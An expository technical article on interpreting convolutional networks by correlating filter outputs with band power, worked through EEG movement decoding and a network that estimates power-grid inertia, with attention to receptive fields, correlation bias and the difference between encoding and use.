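# Correlating convolutional filter outputs with hand-designed input features: the method and the limits of its evidence

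## The question, the network and the signal

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal is faint and noisy, but it changes when a person moves, and differently for a hand than for the feet, so a computer program called a decoder can often identify which of them moved from a few seconds of recording. In older decoders, an expert chooses beforehand what the program measures. For movements, this has mostly been band power, the strength of the signal within one range of frequencies. A convolutional neural network instead takes the raw voltages as input, and during training an algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels on the recordings.

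Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, trained networks of this kind to recognise movements of the hands and feet, and the networks did about as well as the experts' decoder. The team wanted to know whether the networks, like that decoder, had learned to measure band power or had found something else in the voltages. The weights of a deep network are hard to interpret, so they tested this indirectly. They calculated band power by its known formula, over exactly the stretch of signal that can influence a given part of the network, and correlated it with the output of that part. The calculation is simple, but interpreting the result is harder and depends on the signal, the network and what a correlation coefficient measures.

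### Frequency bands, band power and the envelope

An EEG electrode produces a series of voltages, with 250 per second in the data the networks received. Any such series is a sum of slow and fast oscillations, and neuroscientists divide the range of frequencies into bands named after Greek letters. Schirrmeister and colleagues took alpha as 7 to 13 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), beta as 13 to 31 Hz, and 71 to 91 Hz as their sample of the gamma band, whose upper part researchers often call high gamma. A band-pass filter is a fixed operation that removes everything outside one band. It is unrelated to the learned filters of a neural network, which are discussed below.

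Band power measures how strong the remaining oscillation is. It is usually calculated as the mean of the squared voltages. Without squaring, the positive and negative voltages would cancel, and the average would be near zero whatever the size of the wave. For a steady wave of amplitude A, the power is A²/2, so a wave twice as tall has four times the power.

Real brain rhythms are seldom steady. An alpha rhythm may grow and fade over a couple of seconds while the voltage crosses zero about twenty times a second. The envelope is the smooth curve along the tops of the peaks, and it gives the amplitude at each moment. Where the wave is steady, the envelope equals A. The average of the squared envelope over a stretch of signal is therefore twice the band power in that stretch, and since a constant factor doesn't affect a correlation, it can be used in place of band power.

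### Why band power was the natural candidate

Physiologists had described changes in brain rhythms during movement since the 1950s, and Schirrmeister and colleagues checked that their own recordings contained them before they examined any network. When a subject moved a hand, alpha power fell over the hand areas of the motor cortex, more so on the side opposite the moving hand. When a subject moved their feet, alpha power fell near the crown of the head, above the foot area. Gamma power rose in much the same places.

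The standard decoder, filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), uses these changes. Ang, Chin and colleagues (2008) describe its four stages in *Filter Bank Common Spatial Pattern (FBCSP) in Brain-Computer Interface*. First, a bank of band-pass filters splits the recording into frequency bands. Within each band, the common spatial patterns (CSP) algorithm then finds weighted sums of the electrodes whose power differs as much as possible between two classes of movement. It has to combine electrodes because each one picks up a mixture of many sources in the brain, and a well-chosen sum can bring out one source and suppress others. The third stage selects the bands and sums that best separate the classes, and the fourth passes them to a classifier.

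CSP works well only in the right frequency band, which varies from person to person, as Ang, Chin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Filter Bank Common Spatial Pattern Algorithm on BCI Competition IV Datasets*. A filter bank covers several bands, so nobody has to guess the right one. The version in *Facilitating motor imagery-based brain–computer interface for stroke patients using passive movement* has nine bands of equal width from 4 to 40 Hz. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) describe a finer bank in a preprint of *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, with overlapping bands that are 6 Hz wide at low frequencies and 8 Hz wide at higher ones. The researchers extended the bank to 122 Hz for recordings with usable high frequencies, so that the rival decoder also had access to the gamma band.

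FBCSP gives its classifier the logarithm of the variance of each filtered signal. A band-pass-filtered signal averages about zero, so its variance is its power, and the classifier therefore receives only band power. FBCSP had won several EEG decoding competitions, so band power is enough for good decoding, and a network trained on the same task might well have learned to use it. But other features might also be enough, and the network could have learned those instead.

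### The network

A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, along its input. In the first layer of the deep network that Schirrmeister and colleagues built, each filter has ten weights. The layer multiplies ten consecutive voltages from one electrode by these weights, adds up the products, then moves on by one sample and repeats. The filter at one position is called a unit, and it outputs a single number. A filter thus has as many units as there are positions, all with the same weights, and their outputs form a time series, like the voltages.

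Suppose the ten weights trace one full cycle of a wave. Ten samples last 40 milliseconds, so the wave has a frequency of 25 Hz, in the beta band, and the filter responds strongly wherever the voltage oscillates at about that rate. But its outputs swing between positive and negative as the voltage does, so they do not yet measure power. To measure power, the network needs to apply a nonlinear operation, such as one that treats peaks and troughs alike, and then pool the results over time.

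The deep network has five convolutional layers in four blocks. The first block contains the layer of ten-sample filters and a second layer that forms weighted sums across all electrodes, much as CSP does. Each of the other three blocks contains one layer, whose filters span ten time steps of the previous block's output. After its convolutions, each block applies the exponential linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. Max pooling then keeps only the largest of every three neighbouring values. A final classification layer produces four numbers, one per class, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities.

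A unit's receptive field is the stretch of original input that can affect its output. It grows with depth because ten steps in a later layer cover more time than ten steps in an earlier one. From the sizes above, a unit's receptive field spans 10 samples (40 milliseconds) in the first layer, 39 in the convolution of the second block, 126 in that of the third and 387 (about a second and a half) in that of the fourth. This limits what a filter could measure. One cycle of a 10 Hz alpha wave takes 100 milliseconds, so a first-layer unit covers less than half a cycle and cannot measure alpha power reliably. A unit in the third or fourth block covers several cycles.

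The team also built a shallow network modelled on FBCSP, with squaring, averaging and a logarithm as fixed steps. Finding band power in that network would be unsurprising, because its designers built the calculation in. The deep network has no squaring step, and its pooling regions cover only three values, compared with 75 in the shallow network. It is the more interesting case because, if it computes band power, it learned to do so in training.

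### The recordings and the scores

Most of the correlation results come from the High-Gamma Dataset, which the Freiburg team recorded in a shielded cabin with low-noise amplifiers to preserve the weak high frequencies. Schirrmeister describes it in a chapter of his thesis, *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity*. Fourteen healthy subjects watched a screen on which a grey arrow appeared for four seconds at a time. They tapped the fingers of the left or right hand when it pointed to that side, clenched their toes when it pointed down and relaxed when it pointed up. Each labelled segment is a trial. The subjects completed an average of 963 trials each, in up to thirteen runs with all four classes balanced, and the last two runs were the test set. The cap had 128 electrodes, and the decoders used the 44 above the motor cortex.

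The team trained a separate network for each subject on windows of about two seconds, cut from the trials at every possible starting point and given the label of their trial. To classify a new trial, the team averaged the predictions from 625 such windows. In 2017 the deep network classified 92.5% of the test trials in this dataset correctly, and FBCSP 91.2%. When the team added a smaller public dataset, the averages were 84.0% for the deep network and 82.1% for FBCSP.

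The two decoders also made similar mistakes. Both most often confused the left hand with the right, the deep network 70 times and FBCSP 82 times. This is only weak evidence that they rely on the same feature. Some trials are hard for any decoder, because the subject moved late or an electrode lost contact, and left and right hands may be hard to tell apart by any method. Schirrmeister and colleagues read the few significant differences between the decoders' errors as a hint that the deep network had picked up other features too. Scores and errors don't settle whether the decoders rely on the same feature, so one has to look inside the network.

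### Pearson's correlation coefficient

Looking inside means comparing two series of numbers: the band power in each unit's receptive field, and the output of that unit. The measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. For pairs of values x₁, y₁ to xₙ, yₙ with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The numerator grows when both series are above their means or both are below them. The denominator rescales the result to fall between −1 and 1.

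For example, four units of one filter might have alpha power of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in their receptive fields, and outputs of 2, 1, 4 and 5. The means are 2.5 and 3. The deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for alpha power, and −1, −2, 1 and 2 for the output. The products of the paired deviations sum to 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 6. The squared deviations sum to 5 for alpha power and 10 for the output, so r = 6/√(5 × 10), or about 0.85.

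If every output had the opposite sign, r would be −0.85, and the filter would be just as informative about alpha power. Multiplying all the outputs by a hundred, or adding seven to them, would not change r. The square of r, here 0.72, is the share of the variance in one series that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. The coefficient measures only linear relationships.

### Four claims about a filter

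If a filter's output in the trained network has a correlation of 0.85 with alpha power over a whole recording, one could make at least four claims about the filter. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing.

The most modest claim is that the filter's output is *associated* with alpha power, meaning that in these data the two rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. The correlation coefficient measures this directly.

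The output *encodes* alpha power if someone could recover alpha power from the output alone with useful accuracy. A correlation of 0.1 in a long recording may be real, but it leaves 99% of the variance unexplained, and few people would call that an encoding.

A filter *computes* alpha power if its output is a function of alpha power, so that changes in alpha power cause changes in the output. A filter can encode alpha power without computing it. For example, if alpha and beta power drop together at every movement in a set of recordings, an observer could read alpha power quite well from the output of a filter that responds only to beta power, even though a change in alpha power alone would not change that output.

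Lastly, the network may *use* alpha power through the filter, which means that a change in alpha power changes the filter's output and, through it, the network's decision. A filter could compute alpha power perfectly and have no such effect if the later layers gave its output a weight near zero. If a filter ignores alpha power, the network may still use it through other filters.

Schirrmeister and colleagues move between these claims. They introduce the method as a way to show how much information about a feature the network retains, which is a claim about encoding. Later they expect the correlations to reflect whether a filter "might compute an approximation of the squared mean envelope", and they also hope to learn "how much these amplitude features are used by the ConvNet". They use the same coefficient as evidence for all three claims. They recognized that another feature, also correlated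 with the output, could be driving the output instead. They therefore added a second method, in which they changed the amplitudes in the input and recorded how the network's predictions changed.

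## Computing a correlation map step by step

Correlating band power with a filter's output requires two series of equal length whose entries cover the same stretches of the recording. Schirrmeister and colleagues first band-pass filter the signal at each electrode and take its envelope. They then average the squared envelope over a moving window as long as the receptive field. Next, they run the network on the unfiltered signal and record the unit outputs. Finally, they compute the correlation coefficient for every combination of filter, electrode and frequency band, and the resulting table is the correlation map. The bands range from 0 to 119 Hz, just short of 125 Hz, the highest frequency that 250 samples per second can represent.

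### From voltages to band power

The usual way to find the envelope of a band-pass-filtered wave is the Hilbert transform, which produces a copy of the wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the wave is A cos θ, the copy is A sin θ. Squaring both and adding them gives the squared envelope, A², at every point of the cycle, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The next step can use this sum directly.

The 2017 paper calls the feature the "squared mean envelope", which is misleading. The name implies averaging the envelope and then squaring the average, but the paper describes a moving average of the squared envelope, so the squaring comes first. The order matters whenever the envelope changes within the window. Suppose the envelope has the values 2, 2, 2, 2 in one window and 0, 0, 4, 4 in another. The mean is 2 in both, so the squared mean envelope is 4 in both. The mean squared envelope is 4 in the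 first window but (0 + 0 + 16 + 16)/4 = 8 in the second.

Only the mean squared envelope follows band power. The wave in the second window has four times the power of the wave in the first but lasts half as long, so the second window has twice the power overall. In general, the mean squared envelope equals the squared mean envelope plus the variance of the envelope within the window. The ratio of the first measure to the second is 1 in the first window and 2 in the second. This ratio depends on how much the rhythm comes in bursts, so the choice of measure can change a correlation. In very short windows, the envelope hardly changes and the two measures nearly agree. The paper's figure captions use the accurate name, mean squared envelope.

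For decoding, Schirrmeister and colleagues standardized each electrode's signal by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. They skipped this step for the maps because, according to the supplement to their preprint, it might have made the results harder to interpret. The running estimates gave each new sample a weight of 0.001, so they reflected roughly the last 1,000 samples, or four seconds. Dividing by this running standard deviation would have flattened the slow changes in power that the feature is supposed to measure.

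The maps also used all the electrodes instead of the 44 above the motor cortex, and the recording was re-referenced to the common average by subtracting the mean of all electrodes from each one at every moment. The maps therefore probably describe slightly different networks from those that reached 92.5% accuracy. In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) trained the same architecture on 128 electrodes with a common average reference, and their networks classified 88.6% of test trials correctly.

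### How much signal a unit covers

The averaging window has to be as long as the receptive field, and this length follows from two properties of each operation in the network. One is its length k, the number of neighbouring values it combines. The other is its stride s, the number of positions it moves between one output and the next. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula. Starting at the input, one can apply it one operation at a time:

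r_new = r + (k − 1) × S

S_new = S × s

Here r is the length of the receptive field and S is the distance, in input samples, between the starting points of neighbouring units' receptive fields. Both equal 1 before the first operation. The first formula holds because an operation of length k combines k neighbouring units, and each unit after the first extends the receptive field by S samples.

In the deep network, the first convolution has length 10 and stride 1, so r = 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, while S remains 1. The layer that combines the electrodes spans one time step and changes neither r nor S. Max pooling has length 3 and stride 3, so r = 10 + 2 × 1 = 12, and S becomes 3.

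In the second block, the convolution gives r = 12 + 9 × 3 = 39 and the pooling gives r = 39 + 2 × 3 = 45, after which S = 9. In the third, the same two steps give 45 + 9 × 9 = 126 and 126 + 2 × 9 = 144, after which S = 27. In the fourth, they give 144 + 9 × 27 = 387 and 387 + 2 × 27 = 441, after which S = 81. The classification layer combines two neighbouring units, so r = 441 + 1 × 81 = 522, the length of the windows on which the team trained the network.

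The published maps describe whole blocks, so the values after pooling are the relevant ones:

| Output of | Receptive field (samples) | Duration at 250 Hz | Distance between units (samples) | Units per filter in a 522-sample input | Cycles of a 10 Hz wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12 | 48 ms | 3 | 171 | 0.5 |
| Block 2 | 45 | 180 ms | 9 | 54 | 1.8 |
| Block 3 | 144 | 576 ms | 27 | 15 | 5.8 |
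| Block 4 | 441 | 1.76 s | 81 | 2 | 17.6 |
| Classification layer | 522 | 2.09 s | 81 | 1 | 20.9 |

Hartmann and colleagues give the same four block values in their diagram of the network, but they measure durations from the first sample to the last, so 12 samples last 44 ms instead of 48. They give 552 samples for the classification layer, which must be a mistake, since their input is only 522 samples long.

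The growing receptive field also affects whether a network with such small pooling regions can measure power. Schirrmeister and colleagues suspected that three values might cover too short a time to average the signal's variance robustly. Any single pooling step is too short for this, but later layers can continue the averaging, and after the fourth block one output can draw on 441 samples.

### Matching each unit to its window

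The squared envelope has a value for every sample, while a filter has an output only every S samples, so each output is paired with the average of the squared envelope over its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that the receptive field of unit n, counting from zero, starts at sample n × S − P and ends r − 1 samples later. P accounts for padding, the zeros that some networks add at the ends of their input. The deep network has no padding, so P = 0. Unit 10 after the second block covers samples 90 to 134 and is paired with the mean squared envelope over those 45 samples.

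Mistakes are easy to make here because software differs in where it stores a moving average. A trailing average over samples 90 to 134 is stored at sample 134, while a centred average is stored at sample 112. Confusing the two after the fourth block shifts the feature by 220 samples, or 0.88 seconds. Suppose alpha power rises and falls smoothly once every four seconds, and a filter measures it perfectly. The correlation should be 1, but with this shift it would be cos(2π × 0.88/4), or about 0.19. If alpha power rose and fell every two seconds, the correlation would be −0.93, which would wrongly suggest that the filter measures the absence of alpha power.

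The team's fast training method creates another opportunity for error. To save computation, they passed about 1,000 samples, containing about 500 overlapping training windows, through the network at once and reused the results that the windows share. To make a prediction for every window, the program has to apply each pooling step from every possible starting point. With a stride of 3, this produces three series, one for positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, another for 1, 4, 7, and another for 2, 5, 8. The program interleaves them only after the final predictions, so anyone who uses the outputs of an earlier block must first put them in time order. The units of a filter then lie one sample apart, but the receptive fields keep the lengths in the table.

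Padded and residual networks need more care. In a padded network, such as the 31-layer residual network that the team also tested, the receptive fields of the outermost units extend beyond the recording, where there is no envelope to average. The simplest solution is to leave these units out. Residual networks also have parallel paths from input to output. If the paths differ in padding or stride, their receptive fields may have different centres, and even neighbouring units can cover different numbers of samples. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a small example in which one unit draws on six input samples and the next on five. One has to check the alignment of the paths in such a network before choosing a window length.

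Schirrmeister and colleagues joined all trials end to end before computing the correlations, so the correlations reflect variation both within and between trials. Averaging over windows should come before joining the trials, because a window that spanned a join would combine the end of one trial with the beginning of the next.

### The procedure in pseudocode

In the outline below, `r` and `S` are the values for the chosen block, and the slice `a : b` contains the samples from `a` up to but not including `b`.

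```
for each electrode e and band b:
    power[e, b] = envelope(band_pass(recording[e], b)) squared

for each trial:
    out = outputs of the block on the unfiltered trial
    for each unit n, electrode e and band b:
        start = n * S
        feature[e, b, n] = mean(power[e, b] in this trial,
                                samples start : start + r)

join out and feature over all trials

for each filter f, electrode e and band b:
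    map[f, e, b] = pearson(out[f], feature[e, b])

profile at electrode e:  for each b, mean over f of |map[f, e, b]|
scalp map for band b:    for each e, mean over f of |map[f, e, b]|
```

In the outline, filtering comes before cutting the recording into trials, because a band-pass filter gives unreliable values near the ends of its input. For the scalp maps, the team also ran the calculation on an untrained network and subtracted the result.

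### Short windows and long filters

The window lengths affect what a correlation map can show in two ways, both of which are inferred from the arithmetic above and are not findings of the 2017 paper.

Even after pooling, a first-block unit receives only 48 milliseconds of signal, about half an alpha cycle, which is too little to isolate alpha power. In a window that short, an alpha wave near its peak is only a gentle arch, and a slower, taller wave could produce a similar one. As a rule of thumb, two frequencies can be separated within a window of T seconds only if they differ by at least about 1/T. For 48 milliseconds that is about 21 Hz, while the whole alpha band is 6 Hz wide. A first-block filter that responds to alpha waves will therefore also respond to slower rhythms and to part of the beta band, so it cannot be computing alpha power specifically, even if its output correlates with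 alpha power.

The limit falls to about 5.6 Hz after the second block, 1.7 Hz after the third and 0.6 Hz after the fourth. A first-block unit could roughly separate the gamma band of 71 to 91 Hz from its neighbours, because the band is 20 Hz wide and its waves complete three to four cycles in 48 milliseconds. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the growing receptive fields may give the network a fine time resolution for high gamma and a coarser one for alpha and beta, but they say this needs further investigation. Wavelet analysis, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies, involves a similar trade-off.

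The feature can also contain information that never reached the unit. A band-pass filter computes each output value from many neighbouring samples, and it needs more of them when the band is narrower. By the same rule of thumb, isolating a band 6 Hz wide takes at least a sixth of a second, or 167 milliseconds. The alpha power assigned to a 48-millisecond window then depends on about 215 milliseconds of recording, and the unit received only 22% of that. A unit after the fourth block received 91% of the relevant signal, so the mismatch matters much less there.

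This mismatch can raise or lower the coefficient. The outside samples add variation that the unit's output can't reflect, which lowers the correlation. But brain rhythms usually last longer than 48 milliseconds, so the samples inside the window partly predict those around it. A first-block filter can therefore correlate with an alpha envelope that no calculation on its own twelve samples could reproduce. Filtering only the samples in the receptive field wouldn't solve this, because twelve samples are too few to separate alpha from neighbouring frequency bands. For the first block, "alpha power in the receptive field" has no precise value, and coefficients for alpha are best read as associations with the alpha rhythm around the time of the window.

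The moving average gives every sample in the window the same weight, but even in the later blocks, the samples in a unit's receptive field do not all influence its output equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that this influence follows a bell-shaped curve and that only a fraction of the full receptive field has a noticeable effect. They studied visual tasks, but counting the connections suggests a similar pattern for EEG. Of the 45 samples in a receptive field after the second block, the first has one route to the unit through the convolution and pooling positions, while the middle one has 30. Each sample's influence also depends on the learned weights. A filter that puts most of the weight near the middle of its window might therefore compute alpha power quite well and still not reach a correlation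 of 1 with the equally weighted average.

### From coefficients to a profile and a scalp map

The map soon becomes too large to read. The four blocks have 25, 50, 100 and 200 filters. With 128 electrodes and only three frequency bands, the fourth block alone yields 200 × 128 × 3 = 76,800 coefficients per subject. Schirrmeister and colleagues reduce the coefficients in two ways.

A frequency profile describes a single electrode. The published example is for one subject at FCC4h, an electrode on the right side of the head. It starts from a grid with one column per filter and one row per frequency band, coloured by correlation. Sorting the filters by their correlation with the 7–13 Hz envelope reveals any pattern shared with other bands. Averaging the absolute correlations in each row gives one number per band, and the profile is the curve through these numbers.

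Each scalp map covers one frequency band. The value at each electrode is the mean absolute correlation over the block's filters, shown as a coloured dot at the electrode's position on the head. The group map is the mean of the subjects' maps after the untrained network's map has been subtracted from each.

From the first block onwards, every filter combines all electrodes, so it has one output series for the whole head. The procedure correlates this series with the power at each electrode in turn. A strongly coloured electrode on the map is one whose power varies with the filter's output, but the network may give that electrode little weight.

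Taking absolute values before averaging keeps coefficients of opposite sign from cancelling. At FCC4h, some filters had large positive correlations with alpha and beta power and others had large negative ones. Correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 would average to zero, while their absolute values average 0.6. The sign matters little for the claim that a layer encodes band power, since the next layer can reverse it with a negative weight. But without the sign, the scalp map can't show whether a filter's output rises or falls with power.

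Averaging also hides how the correlations are distributed among the filters. Suppose that two of the 200 filters in the fourth block have a correlation of 0.9 with gamma power and the rest have none. The average is 0.009, the same as if every filter had a correlation of 0.009, but someone could recover gamma power from a single filter only in the first case. Taking the largest absolute value in each block would reveal the specialised filters, but it would also favour the later blocks, which have more filters and so tend to have a higher maximum by chance.

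Taking absolute values also makes the average coefficient positive even when the feature and the outputs are unrelated. With n independent pairs of values and no true relationship, the coefficient scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so its absolute value averages about 0.8/√n. Averaging over more filters does not reduce this number, although it would bring the mean of the signed coefficients closer to zero.

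The size of this floor depends on how many pairs are independent. A subject's training set has about 880 trials of 1,000 samples each, but the windows of neighbouring samples overlap almost completely. A four-second trial fits only two 441-sample windows without overlap, which gives 1,760 windows and a floor of about 0.019. If all 880,000 samples counted as independent, the floor would be below 0.001. If alpha power and the filter's output both drift slowly over minutes, the number of independent pairs is smaller than 1,760. With fifty independent stretches, the floor would be 0.11.

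The floor matters most when the reported values are small. Hartmann and colleagues also averaged absolute correlations over filters, electrodes and subjects in a related analysis that altered the input amplitudes, and got averages of around 0.003. Unrelated series would give the same value with about 70,000 independent pairs, so such a number can't be judged without knowing what chance would have produced. Subtracting the floor doesn't correct the value, because the upward bias shrinks as the true correlation grows, and subtraction would therefore make weak correlations look weaker than they are.

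## What trained and untrained networks show

A convolutional network's filter outputs can correlate with the power of its input even before training. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with an untrained one, which has the same layers but random weights, and drew their scalp maps from the difference in correlations. Interpreting these maps requires knowing what the subtraction removes, which may include something the trained network relies on.

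### Why random filters follow the power of their input

The output of a linear filter has zero correlation with power if each waveform and its upside-down copy are equally common in the recording. Turning a waveform upside down reverses the sign of the filter's output but doesn't change the power, so positive and negative outputs balance at every level of power.

After the operations that follow the filter, positive and negative outputs no longer cancel. The exponential linear unit keeps positive outputs and compresses negative ones, so larger swings in both directions raise the average. If the filter's outputs follow a bell curve around zero, their average after this step is 0.16 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.47 for a standard deviation of 2. Max pooling has a similar effect, because the largest of several values scattered around zero is usually positive and grows with the scatter.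 For three independent values, it averages 0.85 standard deviations. Neighbouring outputs of a filter share most of their input, so the growth is slower in a real network, but it doesn't depend on training. Schirrmeister and colleagues noted when discussing their shallow network that, with exponential linear units, the pooled output still grows with the amplitude of an oscillation, though less strongly than with squaring.

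The next layer computes weighted sums of these pooled values. A filter's output tends to rise with the power of the input if its random weights add up to a positive number, and to fall if the sum is negative. An untrained network therefore contains both positive and negative correlations, and their average absolute value can be well above zero.

The output power of a random filter tends to correlate most strongly with the frequency bands whose power varies most. Suppose a signal has two bands whose power varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. If a random filter passes both equally well, its output power has a correlation of 0.995 with the power of the first band and only 0.10 with that of the second. To correlate equally with both, the filter would have to amplify the second band's power ten times as much as the first's. Random weights seldom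 do that, but training can produce weights that do.

Subtracting the untrained map from the trained one is meant to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Both networks have the same nonlinear steps and receptive fields, and receive the same signal with the same strong and weak bands. Where neither network's output is related to the feature, averaging absolute values still gives a positive result by chance, which the subtraction also roughly cancels.

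A correlation can't exceed 1, which limits the difference between the trained and untrained networks' correlations wherever the untrained network's is already high. If the trained network has an average correlation of 0.8 in two bands, and the untrained one has 0.75 in the first band and 0.3 in the second, the differences are 0.05 and 0.5. The first band barely shows on the difference map, even though the trained network's correlation is the same in both.

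### The EEG maps

In the single-subject example from electrode FCC4h, correlations are large with alpha and beta power and somewhat weaker around 75 Hz, in the gamma band. The frequency profile has clear peaks in all three bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues plotted the profiles of the trained and untrained networks as well as the difference between them, so readers can see how much of each peak was there before training, which the difference alone would not show.

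The team drew group difference maps on a single colour scale, one for each combination of block in the deep network and frequency band. The differences grew from block to block. Their pattern over the scalp also came to resemble a second set of maps, which showed how band power correlated with the movement classes, and in the last block the strongest colours were at much the same electrodes. To make the second set, the team built a series for each class that was 1 at time points in that class and 0 otherwise, and correlated it with the mean squared envelope at each electrode.

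One would expect this if training taught the network to keep band power from the places where it distinguishes the movements, and to refine it from layer to layer. The evidence is a visual comparison, though, and unlike the network's maps, the power–class maps have a sign and are specific to each class. Other explanations are also possible. The outputs of deeper blocks follow the class labels more closely, so they could take on the power–class pattern without measuring power. Longer receptive fields can also raise correlations by themselves. Subtracting the untrained network's correlations partly addresses the second problem, because that network has equally long receptive fields, but it doesn't address the first, because the untrained network has not learned the classes.

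### A network that estimates the momentum of a power grid

Linaro, Bizzarri and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous estimation of power system inertia using convolutional neural networks*, applied the method, previously used on brain signals, to the voltage in an electricity grid. They published the maps for the trained and untrained networks and the difference between them. They also removed frequency bands from the input to see which ones the network needed, and these results can be used to check directly what the difference map shows.

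Conventional power stations have heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid, and the kinetic energy of these rotors slows any change in the grid's frequency. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect through electronic inverters, which typically provide no such inertia, so grid operators want to know how much is left. The inertia constant H of a generator is its kinetic energy divided by its rated power S. The team's network estimates the momentum of one area of the grid,

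M = 2 × Σ HᵢSᵢ / f,

where f is the grid's nominal frequency. The area they studied has two generators, rated at 0.7 and 0.8 gigavolt-amperes, with inertia constants of 4.33 and 4.47 seconds. It also has a small synchronous compensator, a rotating machine that supplies no active power, rated at 0.1 with a constant of 0.1 seconds. At 60 Hz the momentum is 2 × (3.031 + 3.576 + 0.01)/60, or about 0.22 GW·s².

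All the data came from simulations of a standard model of the New England grid, in which consumption fluctuated at random. These fluctuations make the voltage oscillate slightly, with a spectral peak near 1 Hz. When momentum rises, the peak moves to a lower frequency, just as a heavier weight on a spring oscillates more slowly. In the first experiment, the team trained a network to tell low momentum (about 0.176) from high (about 0.266) using 60 seconds of one voltage, sampled 40 times per second. Its estimates on new traces were off by 1.79% on average.

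The network has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 filters, each spanning five time steps. Max pooling over four values follows each convolutional layer, and two fully connected layers then estimate momentum. A unit in the last convolutional layer covers 100 samples, or 2.5 seconds, according to the receptive field formula.

The convolutional part of the network is not strictly linear, because it includes max pooling, although its convolutional layers have no activation function and Linaro and colleagues describe it as a linear filter. They report that the simulated voltages follow a bell curve around their mean. With such a symmetric signal, the outputs of strictly linear filters would have had zero correlation with power in any band, so without max pooling there would have been no correlations to map.

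The team divided the range from 0.1 to 20 Hz into 60 bands and correlated the power in each band with the outputs of the 64 filters in the last convolutional layer. The trained network had high correlations in two ranges, from about 0.5 to 1 Hz and from 1 to 3 Hz. The untrained network's correlations were almost as high between 0.5 and 1 Hz, where the signal is strongest. The difference between the two networks' correlations had its main peak at about 1.2 Hz, where the spectrum of the low-momentum voltage also has a peak. The team concluded that the most important features for the estimate lie between just below 1 Hz and about 3 Hz.

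Using another component of the voltage, or training networks to estimate the momentum of a neighbouring area, produced strikingly similar maps, but the errors were significantly larger for the neighbouring area. Two networks can therefore have very similar maps and still differ considerably in accuracy.

The team also used the map to predict correctly where the network would fail. A compensator with more inertia raises the momentum of the area, but it changes the voltage mainly around 5 Hz and above, where the trained network had shown little sensitivity, so the team expected the network to miss the increase in momentum. When the compensator had an inertia constant of 6.1 seconds, the true momentum was 0.197 and the network estimated 0.184. A second network, trained on data that included a compensator with high inertia, estimated 0.197. The map showed that its filters correlated with power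 above about 7 Hz as well as between 1.5 and 3 Hz, which suggests that training had made them sensitive to the newly useful band.

### The components below 1 Hz

When discussing the second network, Linaro and colleagues returned to the high correlations between 0.5 and 1 Hz. They argued that the signal in this range is strong at every level of momentum and drives the filters even in an untrained network. They wrote that these components are "therefore not used by the [convolutional neural network] to perform the classification."

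Their own intervention on the first network suggests otherwise. They used band-stop filters to remove one frequency band at a time from the voltage traces, fed the filtered traces to the trained network, and calculated how well the new estimates agreed with those from the complete signal. Removing most bands made little difference. The three that mattered were 0.7 to 1 Hz, 1 to 1.5 Hz and 1.5 to 3 Hz. The team found that the first of these, which lies entirely within the range they later described as unused, played "the most crucial role".

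The two findings are easier to reconcile if the range from 0.5 to 1 Hz is divided, because the spectrum has one peak near 0.6 Hz that stays in place when the generators' inertia changes and another near 1 Hz that moves. The network's estimates may well depend on the moving peak and not on the fixed one. The errors fit this reading. Removing the band from 0.7 to 1 Hz made the estimates worse for high momentum, whose peak lies at a lower frequency, while removing the bands between 1 and 3 Hz made them worse for low momentum. A network that estimates momentum from the peak's position would need the signal on both sides of 1 Hz. Another of the team's experiments also supports this reading, since changing the grid's damping altered the height of one peak but not its position, and the estimates hardly got worse.

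The map is too coarse to separate these components cleanly. A unit that covers 2.5 seconds can distinguish two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 0.4 Hz. The bands in the map are about 0.1 Hz wide near 1.1 Hz, and isolating one of them takes around ten seconds of signal. The frequencies a unit could respond to therefore overlap heavily between neighbouring rows, and a peak in the difference at 1.2 Hz doesn't rule out sensitivity at 0.9 Hz.

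Even with a finer map, finding that random filters also pass a component would not show that the network ignores it. Suppose all three convolutional layers were frozen at their random starting weights and only the fully connected layers were trained. The trained and untrained maps of the last convolutional layer would then show zero difference in every band, yet the network might estimate momentum quite well from whatever the random filters happened to pass. Something similar can happen in ordinary training when a component is strong. If the starting weights already pass it to the later layers, the filters may change little, and the network learns to use the component in those later layers, which the map doesn't cover.

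A further experiment suggests that the signal below 1 Hz matters. Linaro and colleagues replaced one generator with a virtual synchronous generator, an electronic device that imitates a spinning one, and this markedly changed the voltage spectrum around 1.5 and 5 Hz. The estimates were correct only at levels of momentum where the spectrum below 1 Hz matched that of the original grid. The experiment covered only three levels of momentum, and the spectra differed in several places at once, so it is supporting evidence at most.

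The band-stop test also has a weakness. The signal is strong between 0.7 and 1 Hz, so removing this band takes away much of the voltage fluctuation and leaves a trace unlike any in the training data. The estimates might go wrong for that reason alone, even if the band did nothing to distinguish high from low momentum. A fair comparison between bands would remove the same amount of power from each. The test does show that the network's output depends on the signal between 0.7 and 1 Hz. The claim that the network doesn't use the range from 0.5 to 1 Hz is therefore wrong for at least the upper part of that range, if "use" means affecting the network's decision.

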